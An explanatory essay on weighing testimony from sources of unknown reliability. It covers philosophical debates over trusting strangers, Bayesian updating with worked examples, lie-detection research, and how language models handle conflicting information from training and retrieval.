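# How a learner should weigh testimony from sources of unknown reliability

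## What does it mean to weigh testimony?

In philosophy, testimony is any statement that someone or something offers as true, in speech or in writing. It includes a friend's account of last night's match, a history book, a weather forecast and a web page, as well as evidence given in court. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, start from the observation that much of what people believe they know comes from testimony. People even learn their own date of birth from others. To weigh testimony is to decide how far a statement should change one's beliefs, given where it came from. This is harder when the hearer does not know how reliable the source is, which is often the case.

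Philosophers disagree about what counts as testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes an influential account by C. A. J. Coady, on which a statement is testimony only if it is evidence for what it asserts, the speaker has the competence or credentials to make it, and it is addressed to people who need evidence on an open question. Critics object that if a speaker notoriously unreliable on the subject announced that humans spontaneously combust all the time, the announcement would seem to be testimony even though it is not evidence of anything. Elizabeth Fricker prefers a very general sense of the term, which does not restrict the subject or what the speaker must know about it. The general sense is the workable one for studying unreliable sources, because on Coady's account a hearer would have to establish a speaker's competence before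 knowing whether there was any testimony to weigh.

The encyclopedia also describes Jennifer Lackey's account, which distinguishes what a speaker reasonably intends to convey from what a hearer reasonably takes an act of communication to convey. A historian can learn from a diary whose writer wanted no readers. Much of the text on the web likewise informs people its writers never had in mind.

A source is whoever or whatever a statement comes from, which may be a person, an institution, a website or a language model. Institutions are listed separately from people because, as Deborah Tollefsen argues, a group can apparently testify to something that none of its members believed beforehand. Her example is a report on twelve social and economic indicators that the United Nations Population Commission issued in 2002. The members had divided the work among themselves, and no single member believed,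 for instance, the report's comparison of population trends across the Americas until the report came out. A learner is any person or machine that forms beliefs from testimony. Reliability is how accurate a source's statements are on a given kind of question.

### Honesty and competence

A false statement can come from a liar or from someone who is honestly wrong. Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, calls a speaker trustworthy about a particular utterance if she is sincere in making it and competent on the matter, meaning that if she sincerely asserted it, it would be true. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, require competence and benevolence, and benevolence excludes people who don't care whether what they say is true as well as people who set out to deceive. John Locke, in his *Essay* (1690), listed the integrity and the skill of witnesses separately.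 David Hume, in the *Enquiry* (1748), added warning signs, including witnesses who contradict each other, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak with hesitation or too much vehemence.

A source can have either honesty or competence without the other. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, give the example of a carpenter, who knows a lot about types of wood but may know nothing about neurosurgery. Honesty would not qualify her to discuss it. If she has surplus wood to sell, she may also knowingly recommend the wrong wood, and more training would not prevent that.

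A hearer who only wants to know whether to believe a statement can combine the speaker's knowledge and honesty into a single probability that the statement is true. Suppose a speaker has the right answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten and, independently of that, reports what she really thinks nine times in ten. She then says something true 82% of the time: 81% when she is right and honest, and 1% when she is mistaken and lies, so that her lie happens to be true. The 82% is all a hearer needs to weigh her next statement, as long as nothing changes. If the speaker later has something to sell, she may become less honest, and the hearer then needs to know how much of the 82% depended on her honesty.

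A source's reliability therefore depends on the subject and often on the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that friends are very good at reporting their own taste in music but may be much worse on politics. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. They conclude that trust should depend on the topic, the audience and the circumstances, but concede that such fine calibration takes mental effort, so people often rely on a general impression instead.

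Those impressions form very fast. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov that Sperber and colleagues describe, participants judged the trustworthiness of faces either after a tenth of a second or with no time limit, and the two sets of judgments correlated at 0.73. A longer look changed little, though the correlation doesn't show whether either judgment was right. Fricker thought that few people are expert at hiding insincerity and that a speaker's manner very often gives away a lie. But the research that Sperber and colleagues review suggests that detecting lies from non-verbal behaviour is hard, even for people trained to do it and even when the liars are three years old.

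### Credence and Bayes' rule

Belief comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief written as a number from 0 to 1, so that someone who is 80% confident of a thing has, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a credence of 0.8 in it. The credence a learner holds before a given report arrives is the prior. Bayesians hold that a rational learner revises it by Bayes' rule, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, write in its usual form. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E,

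P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

The same equation holds for the claim that H is false. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E), which is usually the awkward term, and leaves the rule in odds form:

new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds.

The odds of H are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. When the evidence is a report, the likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if its content is true divided by the probability of the report if its content is false.

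Suppose a newcomer to a town gives credence 0.2 to the claim that a certain bridge is closed tonight. A stranger then says that it is closed. The newcomer knows that this stranger is right about such things 80% of the time, whether the bridge is open or closed. The stranger would therefore say "closed" with probability 0.8 if the bridge is closed and 0.2 if it is open, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The newcomer's old odds were 0.2 to 0.8, or 1:4. Multiplying them by 4 gives 1:1, so the newcomer's credence rises to 0.5.

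When the stranger says "closed", the probability that the bridge is closed is 0.5, though people tend to expect 0.8. In 100 evenings like this one, the bridge is closed on 20 and open on 80. The stranger correctly says "closed" on 16 of the 20 closed evenings and mistakenly says it on 16 of the 80 open ones. The newcomer therefore hears "closed" on 32 evenings, and the bridge is closed on half of them. The stranger is still right 80% of the time, but closures are uncommon enough that the mistaken reports of closure are as numerous as the correct ones.

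The words "whichever answer is true" matter too. A nervous stranger might say "closed" on 90% of the evenings when the bridge is closed and on 60% of the evenings when it is open. The stranger misses few closures, but the likelihood ratio is only 1.5, so hearing "closed" should raise the newcomer's credence from 0.2 to about 0.27. Someone who says "closed" about every bridge on every evening has a ratio of 1 and gives the newcomer no information.

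### When the 80% is missing

In practice, the newcomer doesn't know how often a stranger is right. Bayes' rule needs that number, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the stranger is right 95% of the time, again whichever answer is true, credence in the closure should rise from 0.2 to about 0.83. At 60%, it should rise to 0.27. If the stranger is a randomizing source, whose statements have no connection with the truth, it should stay at 0.2. If the stranger is anti-reliable, right only 20% of the time, it should fall to about 0.06, because "closed" from such a person is a reason to think the bridge is open.

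Merdes and colleagues describe the problem using a classic psychological task. An experimenter chooses one of two urns, one with mostly blue chips and the other with mostly red, and a participant has to work out which it is from successive draws. The participant knows the proportions in the original task, but not in Merdes and colleagues' version, where the participant may also systematically mistake red for blue. Measuring instruments can pose the same difficulty as people. For example, somebody may have swapped the ends of a thermometer's scale, so that it reads "hot" when the weather is cold. Madsen and colleagues note that hearers commonly lack an exact figure for a source's reliability, and that on social media they may know nothing about the source at all. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) used simulations to study the harm of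 getting this figure wrong, even for learners who otherwise reason perfectly.

A learner has three things to use in place of the missing number.

One is a default attitude, a level of trust that applies to any source until something speaks against it. Visitors who ask for directions to their hotel rely on this trust, though philosophers dispute whether they are entitled to it without further reasons. Merdes and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that what people say is more often true than not, since communication would hardly be worth the trouble otherwise. That would put strangers' reliability above 50% on average, but it doesn't give a figure for this stranger and this bridge.

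A track record comes closer. If the newcomer had checked the stranger's last twenty statements about roads and found sixteen correct, the newcomer could again put the stranger's reliability at about 80%, with a margin of error. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers could see each time that there was no wolf, and they trusted the boy less. A track record requires outcomes that the learner can check, on the same kind of question, and it is a poor guide to a source whose motives have changed. Fricker ranks it below an understanding of the speaker, because she thinks a theory of someone's psychology predicts better than an unexplained past pattern. Where the two conflict, she thinks the theory should override extrapolation from past successes.

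The remaining substitute is agreement, either with what the learner already believes or with what other sources say. Merdes and colleagues imagine Anna, who believes that vaccines do not cause autism and learns that a remote acquaintance endorses the claim that they do. It seems reasonable for her to think less of the acquaintance as a source and, if she had thought highly of the acquaintance before, to become a little less sure about vaccines. Her beliefs about the claim and the source change together, and formal models that treat reliability as a second unknown are attempts to describe how. But a learner who judges sources by existing beliefs will underrate accurate sources wherever those beliefs are wrong. The newcomer at the bridge could likewise check for agreement by asking another passer-by. Two people saying "closed" is better evidence than one, unless the second heard it from the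 first.

### Where a language model meets testimony

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Testimony can affect what the model produces by appearing in the text developers train it on or in the text someone gives it when it answers.

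Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs a huge number of web pages, books and other documents through the model, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to make the words that came next in each document more probable. If many of those documents state that the bridge is closed, the model becomes more likely to state it too. The procedure scores how well the model's predictions match the document, whether or not the document is true. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. It is part of post-training, the refinement of a model after its main training. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a news account of the International AI Safety Report, improvements in AI capabilities increasingly come from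 post-training.

In retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval, a search system finds documents relevant to a question and places them in the model's input, called its context. The model then answers with those documents available, and its parameters don't change. A model whose training text dates from last year may have learned from many statements that the bridge is open, but retrieval can supply this morning's notice that it is closed.

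The developer selects training text in bulk, long before anyone asks the model a question. Augenstein (2026) observes in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* that information embedded in the weights is hard to correct without costly retraining. Retrieved documents are fewer and can include their author, date and web address. If one is bad, the system can leave it out next time.

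The two can also disagree. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) relays a classification of such conflicts by where they arise. This morning's notice may contradict what the model learned in training. Two retrieved documents may contradict each other, one saying the bridge is open and the other that it is closed. Or the model's parameters may hold inconsistent information, so that it answers "open" to one wording of the question and "closed" to another. Augenstein reports that models often ignore the supplied text when it conflicts with what they learned in pretraining, which here would mean sending the driver to a closed road. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on 5,781 samples in which the supplied texts conflicted, some openly and some only after several steps of reasoning, and found that the models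 fell short there too.

Bayes' rule alone does not help a machine, for the same reason it does not help the newcomer. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps. The system stores claims and revises them by a Bayesian update, which needs a reliability figure for each claim. Ordinary software for extracting claims from text provides no such figure, so every claim entered with the same fixed value, and the system scored 67.1, worse than the 73.5 for keeping the latest claim. When the experimenters kept the arithmetic the same but supplied figures that reflected how trustworthy each source really was, the Bayesian system scored 100, against 74.3 for keeping the latest claim and 48.2 for keeping the most frequent one. The experimenters could supply these figures because they already knew them, so their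 system was in the position of the newcomer who has been told about the 80%.

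## Does a learner need a reason before believing a stranger?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the main philosophical dispute about testimony with an example of two fans who are told that their team won last night. The first hears it from a friend who reports on sport and whom she knows from long experience to be reliable, so she is clearly justified in believing it. The second hears it from a stranger he knows nothing about, and it is much less clear that he is justified. Reductionists think he needs a positive reason to consider the stranger reliable. Anti-reductionists think he may believe the stranger as long as he has no reason for doubt. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018), most philosophers in both camps accept that testimony is an important source of knowledge, and they mainly disagree about how and when people learn from it.

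### Hume's condition and Reid's

In *Of Miracles*, Hume argued that nobody can tell by reflection alone that a report will match the facts. He thought people trust witnesses because they have usually found that reports turn out to be true. They have also learned from experience that people remember fairly well, are inclined to tell the truth and feel ashamed when caught lying. Without those lessons, Hume thought, nobody would trust testimony at all.

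Modern reductionists have turned this into an exact condition. A hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if, and only if, the hearer

- has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, none of which rests in the end on other testimony, and
- has no undefeated defeater, that is, no standing reason to think the statement false or improbable.

A defeater is a reason that cancels or weakens the justification for a belief. If the second fan remembers that his team had no match last night, he has a defeater for the stranger's news. If he then realises that he was thinking of last week's fixtures, he has defeated the defeater. Anti-reductionists think a learner can believe a stranger without a positive reason to trust them, as long as the learner has no undefeated defeaters.

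Their view goes back to Thomas Reid, whose *Inquiry* (1764) appears in *The Philosophy of Reid*. Reid thought that God had given people two matching instincts. The principle of veracity inclines them to say what they think. Reid thought it works even in the greatest liars, and wrote that "where they lie once, they speak truth a hundred times." The principle of credulity inclines people to believe what others tell them. Reid argued that without this inclination, people would give a man's word no more authority than his dreams, and most of them could not find reasons to believe a thousandth part of what they hear.

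Reid also had an argument from childhood. Small children believe nearly everything, and experience makes them more careful. If trust came from reasoning and experience, it should grow as they do, and small children should be the hardest people to convince. This is a good objection to Hume's account of how trust begins. It does less to show that the trust is justified, since people could naturally believe too much. Reid's answer is that natural trust works well because people also have an instinct to tell the truth.

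Tyler Burge defended the default without relying on human nature in this way. In *Content Preservation* (1993), he argued that a person is entitled to accept an intelligible statement that is presented as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. He reasoned that an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, and that a rational source is, other things being equal, a source of truth. The hearer is entitled to accept the statement even without knowing this argument. The obvious objection is that a rational speaker can have excellent reasons to lie. Burge replied that presenting the truth is one of reason's basic functions, whatever the speaker's private interests, so it is lying that needs a special explanation.

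Burge, like some other philosophers, also thinks that the hearer's belief inherits whatever evidence justified the speaker's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that poses a problem for this view. Two detectives each tell someone that exactly one person robbed a restaurant, without explaining why they think so. One has strong evidence that Steph did it alone, and the other has strong evidence that Seth did. The listener seems justified in believing that there was one thief. But if the listener had inherited both detectives' evidence, it would conflict and, taken together, would not support that belief.

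### Can anyone check testimony without using more of it?

Reductionists disagree about what the positive reasons must show. Global reductionists require reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable. If a friend says he has a new puppy, the hearer infers that he probably does because most of what people say is true. Local reductionists, including Elizabeth Fricker, require reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion, for example that this friend is usually right about such things.

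C. A. J. Coady's best-known objection is to the global version. Hume appealed to "our" observation that reports match the facts. If "our" means everyone's, an individual knows about nearly all of these observations through testimony, which is what they were supposed to support. If it means the individual's own, there are far too few. To find out whether Alice told the truth, a hearer may have to ask Bill, and then ask Carly whether Bill is reliable. Unless the hearer checks personally, the chain either comes back to Alice or never ends, and nobody has the time or equipment to check a fair sample of what people say about history, medicine and biology.

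Fricker adds that "testimony in general" is the wrong thing to assess, because people's reliability varies so much with the subject. This objection does not count against local reductionism, which can also be defended against Coady. A hearer who doubts what a friend says about the puppy can go and look at it. After enough visits, the hearer has a track record for this friend on this subject without having asked anyone else.

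The puppy is a favourable example, though, because a hearer can go and look at it, which nobody can do with the Battle of Pharsalia. A hearer could check a historian on the few matters open to inspection and extend the result to the rest, but this assumes that the historian is about as reliable on the rest. Some reductionists therefore replace counting with inference to the best explanation, in which the hearer asks what would best explain why the speaker said something. Often the best explanation is that it is true. This method needs fewer past checks but still requires a good deal of background knowledge about people, much of which the hearer may have learned from others.

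The same difficulty arises when a visitor to a foreign country asks a stranger for directions and is told that the hotel is three blocks ahead. Most people think the visitor may believe this, despite knowing almost nothing about the speaker or about how honestly people there answer such questions. Tim Kenyon replies on behalf of the local reductionists that a hearer who knows little about the speaker can still use the context. People usually know the streets they are walking along, and few of them gain anything by sending a tourist the wrong way. These are reasons to believe the speaker, and the visitor could have learned them at home by direct experience. They would be much weaker where touts earn a commission from a rival hotel, which seems right.

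Young children are a harder case for reductionists. A three-year-old has not lived long enough to test her parents' statements, so the reductionist condition seems to imply that she isn't justified in believing anything they tell her. Fricker holds that adults need positive reasons but accepts that children who are still developing may believe whatever they have no reason to doubt. This exception gives the right answer about children but somewhat weakens the theory, because most of an adult's beliefs about the world grew out of what she accepted as a child.

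In *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers*, Koenig and Harris (2005) ran three experiments with 119 preschoolers to test how much evidence about speakers young children can use. In one experiment, two people named familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. They then gave conflicting names for an unfamiliar object. Four-year-olds asked the previously accurate speaker for information and accepted her name for the object, but three-year-olds did not reliably do so. When one speaker knew the names and the other said she did not, both age groups preferred the one who knew.

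Both sides can use these results. Reid said that children's trust is unlimited only until they meet with falsehood, and these children had just heard false statements. A reductionist can answer that a four-year-old evidently keeps a simple track record and so has more reasons than the objection allowed. But a child can notice that someone has misnamed a ball only if she already knows the word "ball", which she learned by believing somebody. Her check on testimony therefore relies on earlier testimony, as in Coady's circle.

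### Believing too easily

Anti-reductionists avoid these problems by asking little of the hearer, but their opponents reply that this is too little. Suppose someone reads a claim by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. The reader has no particular reason to doubt the claim, so the anti-reductionist condition allows them to believe it. Fricker and others find this plainly irresponsible.

An anti-reductionist can answer that most adults do have a reason to doubt the blogger, because they know how much anonymous writing on the web is wrong. But this answer makes the default trust in testimony more limited than it first appeared. If general knowledge about a class of sources can count as a defeater, the hearer needs to know which class a source belongs to, and working that out is already part of assessing the source.

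Jennifer Lackey designed a case in which this answer is unavailable. Someone sees aliens drop a notebook that appears to say, in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no defeater, because the finder knows nothing about alien writing. The notebook might be a diary, a novel or a practical joke, and its words might not have their English meanings. Believing it still seems irrational. Reid could say that his default rests on a human instinct for honesty and does not extend to aliens, but then a hearer would need some reason to think that a speaker belongs to a kind with that instinct. Burge's principle covers only what someone presents as true and the hearer understands, and he could say that the finder cannot tell whether either condition holds.

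Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson try to meet the charge of gullibility by requiring the hearer to watch for defeaters as well as have none. Such a hearer would notice signs of unreliability if there were any. Quinn, another of Lackey's characters, fails this requirement because he is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he believes everything Kevin says. When Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn has no reason for doubt, but he would have believed Kevin even given overwhelming evidence of a lie. The requirement helps less with the alien notebook, because nobody, however alert, knows what an unreliable one would look like.

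In Lackey's own view, the hearer needs some positive reasons that don't come from testimony, but only enough to make relying on the speaker not irrational. The speaker must also be reliable. The visitor in the foreign street has enough reasons, so the visitor's belief is justified if the passer-by knows the area and tells the truth. The finder of the notebook has no such reasons. Lackey thinks that small children can meet this low standard and therefore need no exemption.

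It is hard to say how much experience a learner needs before believing someone. If a three-year-old's slight experience of her parents is enough, a reader's slight experience of websites may be enough to believe the blogger. A standard strict enough to rule out that reader would probably rule out some three-year-olds too. Lackey can reply that the parents are reliable and the blogger may not be, but that does not explain why believing the blogger seemed careless before anyone knew whether the blogger was reliable.

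### Confirming a source by trusting it

If hearers may trust an unchecked source, it seems they could use that trust to build up a good record for the source. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, examines this with an example from Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable and no other way to tell how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. She does the same for nine more days, then concludes from the ten correct readings that the gauge is reliable.

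Almost everyone agrees that she has learned nothing about the gauge. Anti-reductionists have to explain where she went wrong. If she was justified in believing that the tank was full, and she could see that the gauge read full, it follows that the gauge was right. Ten correct readings would also be very strong evidence that the gauge is reliable, because a gauge that picked at random from five possible readings would be right ten times in a row only about once in ten million attempts.

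An anti-reductionist might say that Roxanne may believe each reading separately but not all ten together, since small risks of error add up. Barnett replies that these risks add up slowly if the gauge is reliable, whereas a random gauge's chance of being right every time falls sharply within days. He concludes that Roxanne made her mistake on the first day, when she believed a reading without already having justification to think the gauge reliable.

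The same argument works for degrees of belief. Suppose that a stranger either is always right or answers yes-or-no questions by guessing, and that a hearer gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. The probability that the stranger's next answer is correct is

½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%.

Barnett, following Roger White, calls this average the source's expected reliability. If the hearer had no view on the question beforehand, and the stranger is no more likely to err in one direction than the other, the hearer's credence in the answer should be 75%. A hearer who put 90% credence in each of a long run of answers would have to think it 80% likely that the stranger is always right, up from 50%, without having checked any of the answers.

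Asking the stranger whether they are always right does slightly better. A stranger who is always right will say yes, and a guesser will say yes half the time, so a yes raises the hearer's credence that the stranger is always right from 1/2 to 2/3. But this works only because the hearer has excluded liars. If the hearer thinks it equally likely that the stranger is always right, guessing, or always wrong, a yes leaves the stranger's expected reliability at 50%, because someone who is always wrong will also claim to be always right. Reid, though he had great faith in testimony, thought it ridiculous to settle doubts about a man's honesty by asking him.

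Barnett's conclusion supports reductionism less than it seems to. He requires the hearer to have justification beforehand for thinking the source reliable, but he doesn't require that justification to come from checking. An anti-reductionist can accept the requirement and say that people are justified by default in thinking other people reliable. On that version, a hearer begins with a favourable opinion of strangers and doesn't improve it by believing them. The argument rules out trusting a source while having no opinion about whether it is reliable.

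### How well people detect lies

Fricker's local reductionism depends partly on her view that a speaker's manner very often reveals a lie. Graham sets out her reasoning in *Deception detection research*. Lying is common, but most liars know that they are breaking a rule, feel guilty and fear discovery, and ordinary hearers can pick up the signs, often without trying. A hearer who watches for these signs and notices none therefore has a reason to believe the speaker that does not come from anyone else's testimony.

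*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) provides the largest body of evidence on this question. It combines 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 true and false messages from 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each assessed 16 messages lasting under a minute. The judges had no special training or equipment and did not know the speakers. On average they classified 54% of messages correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

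The judges classified 47% of the lies and 39% of the truths as lies, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If one statement in twenty is a lie, a hearer who gets the impression that the speaker is lying should raise the probability of a lie from 5% to about 6%. Noticing nothing suspicious is about equally weak evidence of honesty.

Fricker objects that laboratory lies are unlike real ones, because a student whom an experimenter has told to lie has nothing to feel guilty about. On this view, judging such lies badly doesn't show that people do badly in ordinary life, just as a brain in a vat's errors don't show that ordinary perception fails. Graham answers that the research includes police interviews with real suspects, and that speakers' motivation made almost no difference to accuracy. Judges were right about 53.3% of motivated lies and 53.4% of unmotivated ones.

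He also describes an experiment by Timothy Levine that comes close to what Fricker asked for. Students played a quiz for money. The experimenter was called away, leaving the answers in the room, and the student's partner, secretly working for Levine, suggested looking at them. Of 126 students, 30 cheated, and 18 of those denied it afterwards in a recorded interview. They chose to lie, for their own benefit, and had reason to fear discovery. When 127 other people watched a selection of the interviews, they were right about 56% of the honest denials and 53% of the dishonest ones. They were right about 95% of the honest confessions, probably because people seldom confess to things they didn't do. When Levine asked some of the honest students to record false confessions, viewers recognised only 12% of them as false.

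Levine found that some people look honest and others don't, whether or not they are telling the truth. Observers largely agree about who looks honest, but they are often wrong about who is. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found a correlation of 0.59 between judging a speaker deceptive and thinking the speaker incompetent, so an honest but nervous witness may be disbelieved.

When people discover a lie, they seem to do so mostly later and from something other than the speaker's manner. In a study by Hee Sun Park and colleagues that Graham describes, 202 students tried to recall the last lie they had discovered. They had learned of 32% of the lies from third parties, 18% from physical evidence, 14% from confessions and 31% from a combination of methods. They had detected 2% from behaviour alone. The students could report only lies they had discovered, so the percentages don't describe lies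 in general.

Levine, in *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, concludes that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and that the possibility of a lie usually doesn't occur to them. He once regarded this as lazy thinking but now considers it sensible, because communication depends on it and most people are honest most of the time. Studies of how often people lie broadly support him. In diary studies that Graham reviews, students recorded about two lies a day and other adults about one, most of them not very serious. Later surveys found that these averages are misleading, since most people reported hardly any lies and a few reported a great many.

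This evidence counts heavily against reductionists who rely on the speaker's manner, but much less against those who rely on what the speaker knows and stands to gain. It doesn't establish anti-reductionism either. Levine describes how people form beliefs, and on his account the default works because the people around them are mostly honest. Hume could have cited that as an observed match between reports and facts, but he would have had to take it on testimony, and the surveys themselves depend on people telling the truth about how often they lie. The research also covers only honesty, not competence.

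### Vigilance

Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and their colleagues think that people protect themselves better than the lie-detection results suggest. They use the term epistemic vigilance for the mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. They argue from evolution that if hearers believed everything, speakers would exploit them, and listening would stop being worthwhile. Since people have gone on listening, hearers must have had some protection. Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to how pedestrians behave on a busy street, where they trust each other not to collide but stay slightly alert and look more closely when somebody is behaving oddly.

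The mechanisms apply to both the source and the content. Hearers consider whether a speaker is competent and means them well, and they compare the message with what they already believe. A judge watching a one-minute recording of a stranger can do very little of either, because the judge knows nothing of the speaker's history and often has no facts to compare with the message. Vigilance about content also fits how Park's students discovered lies, which was mostly through conflicting information.

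So the laboratory evidence against reading people's faces does not refute much of Sperber and Mercier's position. But a hearer can compare a message with existing beliefs only if they have some on the subject, and the visitor looking for a hotel has none about where it is. The argument from evolution is also weaker for anonymous text than for conversation with neighbours, whom a hearer would meet again and could hold to account.

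An important philosophical question is whether vigilance gives the hearer a reason to believe the speaker. If it runs in the background and the hearer couldn't say what was checked, it looks like the alertness that Goldberg and Henderson require, which anti-reductionists can accept. Fricker requires more than this. She allows that monitoring may be automatic, but thinks that a hearer can generally bring its results to mind, if only as "she seemed perfectly normal", which would give the hearer something to offer in defence of the belief. Bond and DePaulo's results show that this particular defence is weak.

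### The dispute as a choice of prior

Much of the disagreement can be described as one about how reliable a hearer should expect a stranger to be before the stranger speaks. An anti-reductionist starts with a high expectation and lowers it when a defeater (a reason for doubt) appears. A global reductionist would base the starting expectation on the observed accuracy of people in general, and a local reductionist would base it on evidence about this speaker and situation.

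Having no opinion about a stranger's reliability is still a definite position. Suppose a hearer knows nothing about a stranger and so treats every degree of reliability from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The expected reliability is then 50%, and on a yes-or-no question where the hearer has no prior view and expects no bias, the stranger's answer changes nothing. The hearer has in effect decided to ignore strangers, which needs defending as much as trusting them does. This position also implies that a stranger is as likely to be wrong as right about which street this is. Hume and Reid both thought that people are right much more often than that.

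The spread of the prior matters too. Suppose one hearer is certain that a stranger is right 75% of the time, and another thinks the stranger is equally likely to be always right or just guessing between two answers. Both should be 75% confident in the stranger's first answer. If it proves wrong, the first hearer should still expect 75% accuracy from the next answer, while the second should expect only 50%. The second hearer initially trusts just as much but is far more responsive to a defeater, which is close to what Goldberg and Henderson asked for. If most people rarely lie and a few lie constantly, hearers should be more like the second hearer about honesty, and one discovered lie should greatly reduce their trust in a stranger.

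Some of the philosophers' disagreements can't be expressed as differences in a prior. On the assurance view, a speaker who tells someone something also gives her word, and this helps to justify the listener's belief in a way that ordinary evidence doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Lackey's objection, in which Evelyn overhears a friend telling someone else that the ice cream shop is open. Evelyn has the same background information as the person being told, and it is hard to see why her belief should be any less justified. Her credence should certainly be the same. If the assurance view is right anyway, justification depends on something that credence doesn't reflect.

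Lackey's own theory also makes justification depend on more than the hearer's credences. Two visitors with identical evidence might ask similar-looking people the way and both hear a true answer, the first from a resident who knows the streets and the second from someone guessing. Their credences should be equal, but on Lackey's view only the first visitor's belief is justified by testimony, because only the first speaker was reliable.

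Suppose two people both expect strangers to be right 90% of the time and would revise that figure in the same way. One has spent years checking what strangers told her, while the other has always trusted people and never thought about it. They will believe the same reports with the same confidence. Reductionists say that only the first is justified, while Reid and Burge would say that both are. The disagreement is about whether justification depends on where the prior came from, and further evidence about how often strangers are right would not settle it.

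## How far should a single report move a belief?

How far a hearer should believe a stranger depends on what the stranger says as well as on how reliable the hearer expects the stranger to be. Hume held that testimony can establish a miracle only if its falsehood would be "more miraculous" than the event. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that this person "should either deceive or be deceived" or that the event really happened, and he would always reject the greater miracle.

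Richard Price, the minister who had prepared Thomas Bayes's work on probability for publication, argued in 1767 against disbelieving a report whenever the event is less likely than an error by the witness. Anyone who followed that rule, he objected, would reject a great deal that is plainly true (reprinted in Earman, *Hume's Abject Failure*, 2000). Price imagines a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine uncommon facts, for example that someone has reached the age of a hundred or that a woman has had triplets. Each is much less likely than a mistake by the newspaper, but a reader who rejected all nine would be treating a newspaper that is usually right as if it were never right. Similarly, the odds against a lottery coming out in any particular order are enormous, yet people believe a quite ordinary report of the result.

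Price concluded that improbability by itself does not weaken testimony. He thought that if a witness has no wish to deceive and is right nine times in ten, her report makes any event nine times as likely to have happened as not, however unlikely it was beforehand. This is wrong too, and two calculations that go back to Pierre-Simon Laplace's essay on probability (1814) show why.

### Two reports about a lottery ticket

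A lottery has 1,000 tickets. A witness to the draw names the winning ticket 90% of the time, and when she is wrong she is equally likely to name any of the 999 losing tickets. She says that ticket 297 won.

In 10,000 such draws, ticket 297 wins about 10 times, and she correctly names it on 9 of them. Other tickets win the remaining 9,990 draws, and she gets 999 of those wrong. Her mistakes are spread over 999 wrong tickets, so she mistakenly names 297 only about once. She therefore names ticket 297 about ten times and is right about nine times. The hearer's credence that ticket 297 won should rise from 0.001 to 0.9, as Price thought.

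Now suppose that the owner of ticket 297 asks a witness, "Did this ticket win?" This witness also gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the ticket won or lost, and she says yes. In 10,000 draws, she says yes on 9 of the 10 occasions when the ticket wins and on 999 of the 9,990 when it loses. Only 9 of her 1,008 yeses are true, so the owner's credence that it won should be about 0.009. That is about nine times what it was before, but the ticket has still almost certainly lost.

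Both witnesses are wrong one time in ten, and both have told the hearer that ticket 297 won. How far each report should move the hearer's belief depends on how likely the witness was to give it if another ticket had won. The first witness, who was naming the winning ticket, had about one chance in 10,000 of wrongly naming 297, because she could have named so many other wrong tickets. The second, who was only saying whether 297 had won, had one chance in ten of wrongly saying yes, because that was the only mistake she could make. *A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010) makes the general point that beliefs should respond to how someone acquired a piece of information as well as to the information itself.

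The wording of the question matters less than how the witness goes wrong. Suppose the second witness answers by reading the number on the winning ticket, and misreads it one time in ten. She will say yes by mistake only if she misreads some other number as 297. That is as unlikely as the first witness reporting 297 by mistake, so her yes also deserves a credence of 0.9.

Price's own examples include one of each kind. In one, someone draws a ball in the dark from a heap of 99 white balls and one black one, and a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that it was black. Price thought the odds were nine to one that she was right. But if she mistakes each colour for the other one time in ten, the probability is only about 8%, because there are so many white balls to mistake for black. In the other example, Price stipulated that two thirds of the uncommon facts a newspaper prints are true.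 That figure already accounts for how uncommon the facts are, so a reader has no need to discount it again.

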